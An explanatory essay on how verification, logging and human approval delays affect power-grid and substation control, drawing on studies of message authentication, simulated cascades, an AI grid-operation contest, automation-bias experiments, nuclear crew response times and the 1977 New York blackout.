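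Most systems treat such a proof as a plain yes or no. Nikou and colleagues add two time limits. Let t_r be the time of the request, t_d the time of the decision and t_a the time at which the system produced the evidence. The time budget D is the vehicle's distance divided by its speed, and F is the greatest evidence age that the rules accept. Then

response margin = D − (t_d − t_r),

freshness margin = F − (t_d − t_a).

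A negative response margin means the decision came too late to use, and a negative freshness margin means the evidence was too old. The system either permits the request or refuses it for one of three reasons: the integrity check failed, the evidence was stale, or the decision was late. If several reasons apply, it records the first in that order. A yes-or-no gate would grant the request with stale evidence and never report a problem.

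In 50 trials on a quiet network, the whole exchange took a median of 420 milliseconds. The 95th percentile was 559 milliseconds and the slowest trial took 624. Looking up the latest proof of integrity took a median of 20 milliseconds. The rest of the time was spent sending messages, checking the vehicle's identity and doing other processing. Any request would need some of that work, so the audit latency was less than the full 420 milliseconds, but the experiment did not time the other parts separately.

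The measurements give the shortest distance from which a vehicle can make a successful request:

d = v · (Q + φT).

Here v is the speed, Q is the 95th percentile of the delay (0.559 seconds), T is the interval between proofs, and φ is the fraction of that interval that has passed when the request arrives. At 110 kilometers per hour, a vehicle needs 17 meters if the proof is new and 78 meters if the next proof is almost due. If the system produces a proof only every ten seconds, the longest interval its software allows, the worst case is 323 meters.

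Nikou and colleagues applied this to 60 operating points, the combinations of four distances, three speeds and five values of φ. They counted a point as workable if at least 95% of the measured delays would have led to a permit.

| Time between proofs | Workable points out of 60 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 54 |
| 1 second | 52 |
| 2 seconds (the setting in use) | 46 |
| 5 seconds | 35 |
| 10 seconds (the longest tolerated) | 24 |

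Old evidence caused more failures than slow decisions because it used up more time. Of the 14 points that failed at the two-second setting, nine would have failed even if decisions had been instantaneous. The other five failed because of age and delay together. None failed because of delay alone, since the slowest decision took 624 milliseconds and the tightest budget was 655. Making every decision five times slower would have removed 19 workable points, while producing proofs a fifth as often removed 22. The two effects are similar in size, but an engineer can change the interval between proofs in a settings file, whereas faster decisions may need new equipment.

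These losses also depend on a policy choice. The experiment set F equal to D, so the evidence could not be older than the time the vehicle needed to arrive. With a fixed limit of three seconds, all 60 points would have worked at the two-second setting, because the evidence would never have been more than about 2.6 seconds old and no decision was late. Whether three seconds is safe depends on how fast an attacker could alter the roadside computer and exploit it, which the experiment did not test.

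Setting F equal to D also causes late decisions to be recorded as stale instead of late. Suppose both limits are 0.65 seconds, the evidence is 0.1 seconds old when the request arrives, and the decision takes 0.8 seconds. The decision is late, but the evidence is by then 0.9 seconds old, and the system records "stale" because it tests for staleness first. An engineer reading the log might order more frequent proofs, which would not help, because even a proof made at the moment of the request would be 0.8 seconds old by the time of the decision. Late refusals can appear in the log only if F is larger than D, or if the system produces its evidence after the request arrives. Recording both margins with each decision would also reveal them.

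The study covers one platform and one simulated vehicle at constant speed. Only seven trials used a congested network. Their mean delay was 539 milliseconds, against 423 on the quiet network, which shows that congestion slows decisions, but seven trials are too few to measure the effect precisely. A real intersection also needs time to stop the cross traffic, so the true budgets are shorter than D. Because the timestamps recorded only whole seconds, Nikou and colleagues calculated the evidence age from the interval. The decision program also ran on the computer it judged, so an attacker in full control of that computer could have ignored a bad result.

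Control-room measurements can be just as old. If a line can carry its overload for five minutes, a ten-second delay in the measurements uses up 3% of that time. If the line will trip within ten seconds, all the available time may be gone before anyone starts checking.

### Signatures on protection messages

Time limits are much shorter inside a substation. Many modern substations send trip commands over an Ethernet network as GOOSE (Generic Object Oriented Substation Event) messages, which are defined in the international standard IEC 61850. The standard requires the most urgent messages to arrive within 3 milliseconds, less than a fifth of an alternating-current cycle. The messages have no built-in security, so anyone who gets onto the network could send a false command to open a breaker. The receiving device therefore needs to verify each message within those few milliseconds.

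A companion standard, IEC 62351-6, first recommended digital signatures based on the RSA method. The sender signs each message with a private key, and every receiver checks the signature with the matching public key. In *Authentication of GOOSE Messages under Timing Constraints in IEC 61850 Substations*, Elbez, Keller and Hagenmeyer ran the recommended type of signature on a laptop processor. It took 4.3 milliseconds, so the message would have missed its limit even with no network delay. They used a 1,024-bit key. The 2,048-bit keys that the US standards institute NIST had recommended since 2013 take longer to process. The same edition of the standard advised against encrypting messages with a 3-millisecond limit, so its drafters knew that such messages left little time for processing.

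The alternative is a message authentication code. Sender and receiver share a secret key, and the sender combines it with the message to compute a short code. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. On the same laptop processor this took 16 microseconds, while the signature took about 270 times as long. Elbez and colleagues also collected results from earlier work on other machines.

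| Processor | RSA, 1,024-bit key | Symmetric code |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 9.2 ms (4.3 ms for the recommended type) | 0.016 ms |
| Server | 0.3 ms | 0.004 ms |
| BeagleBone Black, a small single-board computer | 5 to 7 ms | 0.023 ms |
| Raspberry Pi 2, another single-board computer | 10 to 12 ms | 0.053 ms |

Only the server processor met the limit with RSA, and substations do not use that kind of hardware. The gap widens with longer keys. In *Authentication of Smart Grid Communications using Quantum Key Distribution* (2021), signing and verifying one message took about 160 milliseconds with a 4,096-bit RSA key, compared with less than 2 milliseconds with a symmetric code. Both programs ran in Python, a relatively slow language, so the ratio is more informative than the times.

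The first version of the standard was a technical specification, according to Brunner in *Securing IEC 61850*, and the 2020 revision recommends symmetric codes. *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (2026) attributes this recommendation to the slowness of RSA, and points to a case with an even tighter time limit. Substations also transmit streams of current and voltage measurements, with a new message every 0.25 milliseconds. A check that takes longer than that on average falls further behind with every message.

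Herath, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850*, tested the newer method against simulated attacks on GOOSE messages. Verifying a code took 0.38 milliseconds on average and 0.64 at most. Checking the order of the messages took 0.25 milliseconds on average, and both checks together took 0.54 on average and 0.88 at most. Including the sender's work, they put the total below 2 milliseconds, within the GOOSE limit. But an average of 0.38 milliseconds per code would be too slow for the measurement stream unless several checks ran in parallel. Their computer was modest and they had not optimized the software.

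The attacks showed that neither check is enough alone. The code check stopped forged messages but accepted a genuine message that the attacker had recorded and resent, because the message's code was still valid. The order check caught the repeated message but accepted a careful forgery. When the attacker flooded the network with 1,000 messages a second, the order check lost track of the sequence and began to discard genuine messages too. A check that fails closed can cause a missed action, since a real trip command might be among the discarded messages. Using both checks stopped all three attacks, because the code check removed the forgeries before they reached the order check. If the attacker blocked genuine messages in the network, however, the order check could only report that they were missing. The tests used a testbed with a simulated relay, so they do not show how the devices in a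 particular substation would perform.

The faster method also weakens accountability. *Caching-based Multicast Message Authentication in Time-critical Industrial Control Systems* (2023) notes that signatures provide non-repudiation, meaning that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. A shared key does not provide this, because any device that holds it could have produced the same code. After a wrongful trip, the code would show only that the command came from someone with the key, so investigators would need other records to establish which device sent it.

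### Writing the record before the action or alongside it

A controller can store a record before it acts or while it acts. Storing the record first adds the writing time to the audit latency. Doing both at once adds almost no delay, but a power failure before the write finishes could leave an action unrecorded.

Writing to the log first adds a delay that depends on the storage. As a rule of thumb, a forced write to a spinning hard disk takes up to about ten milliseconds, since a disk at 7,200 revolutions per minute needs 8.3 milliseconds for one turn. A good solid-state drive may take a millisecond or less. Waiting for a second computer to confirm a copy adds a network round trip. Making the log tamper-evident need not add much delay. Each entry can carry a code computed from its own contents and the previous entry, and the times Elbez and colleagues measured suggest that such a code takes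 tens of microseconds. An RSA signature would add several milliseconds to each entry.

Occasional slow writes can matter more than the median write time. Suppose 98 of every 100 log writes take 1 millisecond and the other two take 50 because the drive is busy. If the system must write the record before acting, the median delay is 1 millisecond and the 99th percentile is 50. Writing the record in parallel adds almost no delay, even when the drive is busy. A protection command with a 3-millisecond limit would miss it twice in every 100 attempts if it had to wait for the record, but a load-shedding decision that is allowed several minutes could wait every time.

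Those figures are illustrative, and a grid company would have to time its own equipment under load to know how long its slowest writes take. Slow writes are most likely when many events happen at once, as in a cascade. The simulated wildfire-monitoring system, for example, took longer to confirm its records during a burst of alerts.

### Late responses in simulated cascades

Researchers study the effects of delay on simulated grids because they cannot repeatedly black out a real region. *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics* (Anghel, Werley and Motter, 2007) compares immediate action with no action after four lines fail. Shedding 108 megawatts of load immediately removes every overload. If the utility does nothing, the overloaded lines disconnect and the cascade cuts off almost 1,000 megawatts. The comparison shows that acting can prevent a much larger outage, but it does not show how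 long the utility could have waited.

In *Modular Control of Discrete Event System for Modeling and Mitigating Power System*, Al-Rousan, Wang and Lin (2025) tested communication delays of zero, one and two seconds on a grid with 300 nodes. Each node has its own controller that can shed load or change generation nearby. They disconnected two lines at once and ran the cascade with each delay. The controllers responded later as the delay grew, and the researchers report that this can increase the losses and in some cases make the control fail. They tested only one scenario, with delays of up to two seconds, so the results do not show how a three-minute approval would affect the grid.

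The same study helps compare acting quickly on local information with waiting for a fuller picture. Over many random failures of two lines, the median loss was 4,454 megawatts without any control, 2,770 with the local controllers and 1,782 with a central controller that had data from the whole grid. In one case on a smaller grid, the local controllers cut 113 megawatts, while the central one needed to cut only 13. But these comparisons assumed that information travelled without delay, which favors the central controller because its messages have further to go. A long enough delay would eliminate the central controller's advantage, but the study does not give a figure for that delay.

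Acting earlier is not always better, even in a simulation where the controller knows everything. *Power Grid Vulnerability to Geographically Correlated Failures* (2012) models a large failure around San Diego on a map of the western US grid. Lines then fail in a cascade, round by round. The controller can shed load only once, and must remove every overload while cutting as little as possible. The table lists the share of demand still served at the end.

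| Round in which the controller acts | Demand still served |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 20 | 41% |
| 50 | 36% |
| Never (the cascade ends in round 74) | 34% |

Acting in the first round was worse than doing nothing, probably because a single action had to clear every overload. In another run of the San Diego failure, the most overloaded line carried 775 times its capacity in the first round and 15 times in the fourth, so a controller that waited had much less to correct. Real relays would disconnect such a line almost at once. A controller that could act repeatedly might do better by making a small cut early and a larger one later. The rounds do not correspond to seconds, and finding the best one required simulating the cascade in advance. The result shows that acting as soon as possible can be the wrong rule for a large and irreversible cut, but it does not establish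 that operators should wait.

Fast action can also go wrong because the calculation behind it is faulty. In *Identification and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Power Grids with Protective Actions* (2019), load shedding and changes in generation at the fourth step made most cascades less damaging, but cascades that began on three of the lines became worse. In those cases, the program had failed to find the best solution and the grid carried out its faulty answer anyway. Checking whether the program had found a solution would take a computer almost no time.

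None of these simulations includes a person who has to read and approve a proposal. They delay a message or a step of the cascade, and readers have to infer the effect of a human check from those delays. The San Diego study and the one by Al-Rousan and colleagues also use a simplified power-flow calculation that leaves out voltage, so they cannot represent a collapse in which low voltage plays a part.

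### A contest in warning the operator

"Learning to Run a Power Network" is a series of contests in which AI agents operate a simulated grid. In an earlier round, one agent made 20 switching actions in four hours, some in combinations of three to five. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) says that operators find combinations of more than three hard to study. An operator asked to approve such a plan could spend a long time on it and still not know whether it was sound.

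The 2021 contest, which about 100 people entered, therefore tested whether an agent can detect when it needs help. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. Each agent ran a 36-substation grid through 24 week-long scenarios in five-minute steps. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. A line also disconnected automatically if it stayed overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes, and the scenario ended if any customers lost power.

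An agent could send an alarm naming one of three areas as the source of the trouble. The organizers wanted the operator to have about 35 minutes to study the problem, so an alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. Each alarm used one unit of an "attention budget" that held at most three units and recovered at 1.5 units a day, so an agent that raised an alarm at every overload would have none left for the overload that led to failure. An agent lost 200 points if it failed without a valid warning and earned 100 if it avoided failure.

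The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 scenarios. One gave a valid warning in five of its eight failures and the other in four. In six of the seven failures without a valid warning, the closest alarm came only ten minutes before the collapse, often just after the opponent had taken out an important line. In the seventh, the alarm came 75 minutes ahead, which was too early to count, and the agent then ran out of attention budget. Only one of the nine valid warnings earned full marks for both timing and area. Some of the good timing was luck, because in two scenarios the agents would probably have sent another, later alarm if they had not used up their budgets.

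The winning agent did better partly because it first searched up to four steps, or 20 minutes, ahead for actions that would clear an overload, and raised the alarm only if it found none. The runner-up combined fixed rules with a neural network that estimated whether an alarm was appropriate, as *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes. The runner-up reacted more readily to overloads, sent more alarms (0.78 a day against 0.63) and spent 10% of the time with less than one unit of attention left, compared with 1.5% for the winner.

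Marot and colleagues also attached a simple alarm rule to two other agents. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 failures by an agent that never acted, but in only 10 of 24 by an agent that actively tried to solve problems. Simulating the loss of vulnerable lines in advance raised these counts to 21 and 13. A passive agent's failures are easy to foresee because an uncorrected overload usually leads to failure. An active agent fixes the easy problems and fails on the hard ones, so making a controller more capable can make its failures harder to predict.

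The contest used an attention budget in place of human operators, and alarms changed nothing in the simulated grid. The results therefore show how often an operator would have had between 10 and 60 minutes' notice, but not whether the operator would have understood the problem, taken the right action or trusted the next alarm. The agents also did not stop and wait after sending an alarm, so the contest did not measure the delay that approval would add.

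### When only some operators have AI

In the contest, a single agent controlled the whole grid. Real grids have many operators, and some will adopt AI before others. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organization RAND, models this as a game. Some players run generators and choose how much power to produce. Others, called load aggregators, choose how much to take for groups of customers. Each player pursues its own profit, but all lose when production and consumption do not match. Players change their choices one at a time, usually picking a good option and occasionally a bad one.

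Tapia and colleagues gave some of the players one AI advantage at a time: more options to choose from, more frequent turns, more reliable communications, or a greater tendency to pick the best option. They ran each arrangement 50 times, for 1,000 turns per run, with one to twelve AI users among the generators and the same number among the aggregators.

Only the wider choice of options caused problems; more frequent turns, the model's version of faster decisions, did not. With few AI users, the total benefit to all players rose and stayed high. As the number of AI users grew, more runs slid into a much worse state and stayed there. Players without AI could move only a little from their current output or consumption, so their occasional mistakes were small and the next player could correct them. AI users could jump to any level, and one bad jump could be too large for anyone else to offset.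 Limiting AI users to small moves as well stopped the slide, although the final result was somewhat worse than with a few unrestricted AI users.

In a plain-language account of the work, RAND says that operators without AI struggled to understand the unexpected moves of operators who had it. The model does not include this confusion, since its players without AI clearly see the benefit of nearby options but cannot move far enough to repair the damage.

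The model also has no line overloads or cascades, and its turns have no length in seconds, so it cannot show whether a faster decision would prevent a blackout. Its AI users are not AI systems but players following the rule that the original version of the game, by other researchers, gave to everyone. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce that version's results. They recommend human oversight or keeping AI out of critical roles, but simulated neither. Their results more directly support limiting how far a single decision can change production or consumption, and software can enforce such a limit without waiting for a person.

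## Experiments on people who must verify, explain or answer for a decision

The load-shedding calculations assumed a check that wrongly confirms only 5% of false alarms. People who supervise automation can do much worse. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to press. These students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

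The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown that each was wrong, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six. The aid still improved the overall score, from 83.7% to 88.7%, because it was usually right. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

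### Answering for the result

One remedy is to return responsibility to people. In an experiment published in 2000 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, relied less blindly on an automated aid. In a 2019 thesis that reviews this research, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins reports that people held accountable missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions.

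A 2017 experiment by Shah and Bliss had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors unless they were accountable for their performance.

Professionals responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots used to highly automated cockpits. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) report the same link between felt accountability and checking in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. The link may not be causal, since a careful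 pilot is likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots also already answer for their flying at work, so being made accountable in an experiment may add little. Grid operators are in much the same position, so the student experiments probably overstate how much another accountability rule would help them.

The point at which people learn that they will have to explain themselves matters more than the point at which they do it. Research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people often criticize their own reasoning in advance if they expect to justify their views to an audience whose opinions they don't know, and if they learn this before they see the evidence. A 1999 research review that Wilkins cites came to a similar conclusion. An operator who knows that someone will examine every load-shedding order the next morning has been told before seeing the evidence, and doesn't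 have to write anything before acting. The operator may still take longer, because double-checking takes time, but can cut the checking short when the line is about to trip, which a mandatory form does not allow.

Wilkins tested a review of this kind on 40 people who played a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in their scores, but not in any of six workload ratings, including time pressure. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase in workload.

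### Writing down a reason

Having to write a justification can improve a judgment. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability*, 247 students watched videos of four simulated subordinates and rated their performance. Those who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing rated more accurately. But the experimenters also told some students that the subordinates' previous ratings had been too low, and in that group, the students who had to justify their ratings gave more favorable ones than those who did not. Accountability made people more careful, but it also biased them towards what their audience seemed to want. It could similarly bias an operator whose managers have complained about needless blackouts.

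Other researchers found no benefit from having people justify how they reach a judgment (*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*). The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which this requirement did make judgments more accurate. In that experiment, people could work out how much weight each piece of information deserved, a task that systematic thinking helps with. The effect of justification is less clear for judgments based on memories of similar cases, which is probably how experienced operators recognize many faults.

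Requirements also affect people's decisions when they make one choice more work than the other. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company emissions reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Half the workers could reject a figure with a click, while the other half also had to enter the correct value. Those who had to enter a value rejected significantly fewer figures. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the workers' other characteristics.

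The extra work therefore shifted the balance between two kinds of error without making the check much better or worse. A control room would create a similar incentive if it required a written reason for rejecting the machine's proposal but only a click for accepting it. Operators would probably accept more proposals, including bad ones. Requiring equally long entries for both decisions would remove this bias, but writing them would still add delay.

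The kind of error affected how often workers caught it much more than the extra work did. Workers caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. By analogy, a grid operator asked to verify a switching plan might notice a wrong line number but miss a faulty assumption about how power will flow afterwards. A simulation could test that assumption more reliably, in a minute or so.

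Spending longer on the task helped only a little. Time and accuracy were practically uncorrelated across workers. When Beck and colleagues grouped the workers by total time and adjusted for other differences, the slower groups were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct figures. Offering the top tenth of performers a £0.75 bonus had no clear effect. Workers who were skeptical of AI did better than those who liked it, mainly because they missed fewer errors.

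### Reading the machine's reasons

An operator needs time to read the reasons that a program attaches to its proposal. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured that time with a logic puzzle. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each patient's symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended a medicine and named an intermediate symptom that led to it. Its recommendations averaged 0.70, so participants had good reason both to use them and to check them.

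In the main experiment, 316 people each worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation together with the puzzle, some saw them only after giving their own answer and could then change it, and some had no AI. Half the participants saw a clock counting down the session and another suggesting 60 seconds per puzzle. The last column of the table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or second-best.

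| Help from the AI | Timers | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Agreed with poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Shown with the puzzle | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Shown after a first answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without the AI, people under time pressure worked almost twice as fast and scored much lower. With the AI, they also sped up a great deal but lost only 0.03 points, so good advice can remove most of the usual trade-off between speed and accuracy. Under time pressure, having to answer before seeing the advice added 14 seconds per puzzle and made people less likely to agree with poor advice. The scores of the two groups with AI did not differ significantly. At these speeds, a person would finish seven puzzles in five minutes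 when the advice came first and five when it came second.

The extra seconds seemed to help some people more than others. Swaroop and colleagues split the participants into two groups by how often they agreed with poor advice, a habit that stayed fairly stable through the session. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the people who agreed more often scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The others scored about the same either way and were faster with the advice first. The researchers found this pattern by exploring their data rather than testing a prediction, so it needs repeating before anyone uses it to assign checks to operators.

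Earlier studies that Swaroop and colleagues review disagree about how much extra time is needed. In one, people took no longer when they answered before seeing the AI's advice than when they saw the advice first. In another, people annotating clinical records spent extra time on cases the AI got wrong but were still less accurate on them than on cases it got right. A third found that giving people more time made them less likely to stick to the AI's suggestion. Beck and colleagues cite research in which misleading explanations reduced performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

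In the alien puzzles, anyone could check the explanation against rules on the same screen. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, which summarizes a Stanford analysis, explanations reduce overreliance only under certain conditions, especially when engaging with them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinize the answer. The explanation "line 12 will carry 108% of its rating" meets the first condition if the operator can see the flow on line 12. An explanation that depends on the calculated flows in hundreds of other lines fails that condition, because the operator cannot verify those flows in 40 seconds. Reading it would add to audit latency without making a wrong proposal easier to catch.

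The puzzles cannot measure how much operators gain from long experience with their own grid, because everything participants needed was on the screen. The scores also come from people who could move on to the next alien after a mistake. Swaroop and colleagues say they don't know whether experts under time pressure would behave the same way.

### Prompts and repeated approvals

People may not verify something even when told to. In a second experiment for NASA, Skitka had 144 students fly the simulated aircraft, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid. In training, some crews learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. A third group learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what errors this causes and how to avoid them.

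The "Verify" prompt did not change how many wrong instructions crews followed. Having a second person made no difference either, although the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve. Only the training made a difference. Crews trained about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for crews told that they must verify and 3.84 for crews told that they could. None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that crews missed.

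The load-shedding example optimistically assumed a false-alarm rate f of 5%, which these results can replace. Crews told only that they could check followed 64% of the wrong instructions. If f is 64% and everything else is unchanged, the longest check worth running falls from 5.5 minutes to 1.7. If f is 43%, the rate for crews trained about errors, it falls to 2.9 minutes. A trained grid operator may do better than either group of students. But a company that allows three minutes for approval should find out how many bad proposals its operators stop, because that can determine whether a three-minute check helps or does harm.

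Rubber-stamping can also develop gradually through approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering the same request repeatedly. Skitka's experiment shows that a prompt can be useless on average, but not that it helped at first and then stopped helping. Beck and colleagues' workers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest, a drop of about a third. Practice must explain some of that drop, and the later tables were different, so it does not prove that the workers had become careless. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to mix deliberately wrong proposals into a long shift and record response times and the share of bad proposals that operators reject.

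Hurrying can also become a habit. In a smaller experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people solved the alien puzzles in four five-minute blocks, with timers on in alternate blocks. After people had worked with the timers on, they kept up much the same pace with them off. If operators behave similarly, they could keep approving requests quickly on the calm days after a week of storms.

Prompting people less often would not necessarily make them scrutinize each prompt more closely. In the larger alien experiment, some participants received the AI's advice at the start of only some puzzles. Without time pressure, they agreed with poor advice more often than participants who received the AI's advice at the start of every puzzle. The advice seems to have been more persuasive because it was rarer. The effect disappeared under time pressure, however, and receiving advice is not quite the same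 as approving a proposal.

Most of these experiments used students or online workers, who lost nothing when they approved a bad proposal. They may check less carefully than a professional whose mistake could black out a city. But they also had no alarms ringing, no manager on the telephone and no reason to fear an inquiry. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, note that experts also rely too much on automation, and the NASA pilots made such errors too. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of several effects than for their size, and they are weakest as evidence of how many seconds a written justification would take in a real control room.

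### What two minutes of documentation can cost

Nuclear engineers have studied operators' response times for decades because they need to estimate the chance that a control-room crew will work out what has gone wrong before an accident damages the reactor. Swain and Guttmann (1980) issued a draft of their method for comment in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The final version, from 1983, contains a time-reliability curve, which shows how the chance that a crew has not yet diagnosed a problem falls with time after the first clear sign of it. For a single abnormal event, the chance is 100% after one minute, 10% after ten, 1% after twenty and 0.1% after thirty.

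These round numbers came largely from expert judgment, and according to the handbook, those from ten minutes onwards could be ten times too high or too low. Between ten and thirty minutes, the chance of failure falls tenfold every ten minutes, so each lost minute multiplies it by about 1.26. If a crew has 20 minutes and must spend two of them on documentation before continuing its diagnosis, its chance of failure rises from 1% to 1.6%. If it has only 12 minutes, the same delay raises the chance from 6.3% to 10%.

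Documentation might also help the crew notice a mistake. To make up for the two lost minutes, it would have to prevent about 37% of the failures that would otherwise occur. A form that requires the crew to compare its diagnosis with the instruments could do that, but one with fields only for names and times probably would not.

In the 1980s, the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, timed crews from six US nuclear plants in simulators, according to a course from the Idaho National Laboratory. The institute collected more than 1,000 data points on 117 types of action. The results supported a strong link between the time available and the chance of responding in time, at least when time was short, but did not support the other influences the researchers had expected. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also published a method that uses curves from simulator data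 for diagnosis and treats the physical action separately.

The industry method describes response times with two numbers, the median H and a measure of spread σ. If T is the time available for a response, after subtracting the time needed to carry out the action, the chance that the crew has not responded is

1 − Φ( ln(T/H) / σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an action that crews should take as soon as a signal appears, the average σ was 0.57 at pressurized-water reactors, one of the two types tested. The table assumes a median of four minutes and shows what happens when a two-minute documentation duty comes out of the available time.

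| Time available | No response in time, without the duty | No response in time, with the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 35% | 69% |
| 10 minutes | 5.4% | 11% |
| 20 minutes | 0.24% | 0.42% |

The duty prevents a timely response in about one in 560 events when 20 minutes are available, and in about one in three when five minutes are available. Five minutes is a realistic short-time emergency rating for a power line. A telephone call can take as long as a form, as one did during the 1977 New York blackout.

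The percentages depend heavily on σ, which ranges from 0.26 to 0.88 for this kind of action. With ten minutes available, the duty raises the chance of a late response from 0.02% to 0.4% if σ is 0.26, and from 15% to 22% if σ is 0.88. According to the Idaho course, the method is overly optimistic when time is not the main constraint, so the figures for 20 minutes are probably too low. Even so, they come from trained crews with written procedures, which makes them a better guide to a control room than the puzzle experiments.

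A simpler nuclear method, SPAR-H, starts from a 1% chance of a wrong diagnosis, which is multiplied by ten if the crew has barely enough time and divided by ten if it has extra time. A documentation rule that uses up a crew's spare time could therefore raise the estimated chance of error from 0.1% to 10%, even if the crew finishes before the deadline. The multipliers are broad categories and don't measure the effect of paperwork. Design rules for nuclear plants avoid part of the problem by limiting how soon a plant may depend on its operators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, covers failures in detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding, acting and coordinating with other teams.

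Some recording is worth the time it takes. One of the industry's methods estimates that a crew will skip a separate, clearly marked step in a procedure 0.3% of the time if it doesn't track its progress, and 0.1% of the time if it ticks off each step as it goes. A tick takes a second or two and leaves a record that a later reviewer can use.

Clearer signals can reduce the risk of a late response by more than documentation increases it. When crews at pressurized-water reactors had to wait for a specific second signal before responding, their response times varied less, with an average σ of 0.38. If the median is again four minutes and ten minutes are available, the chance of a late response after such a signal is 0.8%, and two minutes of documentation raises it to 3.4%. That is still lower than the 5.4% for crews whose response times varied more and who had nothing to document.

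## Blackout investigations: delay, and fast action that was wrong

Official investigators have studied four large blackouts in which action came too late to stop a spreading failure. Most of the delay occurred because people did not know what had happened, had too little training or had poor tools. As far as the investigations show, required checks caused only a small part of the delay. In all four blackouts, automatic equipment that acted within seconds also made the failure worse.

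### New York, July 13, 1977

Consolidated Edison (Con Edison) supplies New York City and most of Westchester County. At 8:35 on the evening of July 13, 1977, its customers were using 6,091 megawatts, about 2,200 of which came from other utilities. FERC's *The Con Edison Power Failure of July 13 and 14, 1977* (1978) traces the next hour minute by minute and includes transcripts of control-room telephone calls.

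Lightning struck two lines north of the city at 8:37. Con Edison lost 1,310 megawatts, partly from its most heavily loaded generator and partly from a tie (a line to another utility's grid). The remaining ties made up nearly all of the loss, and only one line went above its normal rating. The system operator, the only person with the authority and the means to disconnect customers, waited eight minutes before asking the city's power plants for more output. They delivered less than he expected. Nobody had told him that some gas turbines were under inspection, and he had let the crews of others go home earlier in the evening.

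At 8:55:53 lightning struck two more lines. Con Edison lost its last tie to the northwest, which had been carrying 1,044 megawatts, and a faulty relay disconnected an undamaged line from the north. The other large line from the north, Line 80, was now carrying 1,356 megawatts, above its short-time emergency rating of 1,016. Con Edison's procedure required the operator to correct such an overload within five minutes, so his deadline was about 9:01.

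The New York Power Pool, which coordinated the state's utilities from a control center near Albany, could see the overload too. At 8:56:54, a minute after the lightning, its senior dispatcher told the operator to shed load, and he repeated the advice in four more calls over the next nine minutes. At 8:59 he asked for a cut of 400 megawatts. He said the operator only had to "hit the button there and shed it and then you worry about it afterwards". But the dispatcher could not disconnect any of Con Edison's customers himself. "I don't have any buttons to push here," he told a colleague at a neighboring power pool later that evening.

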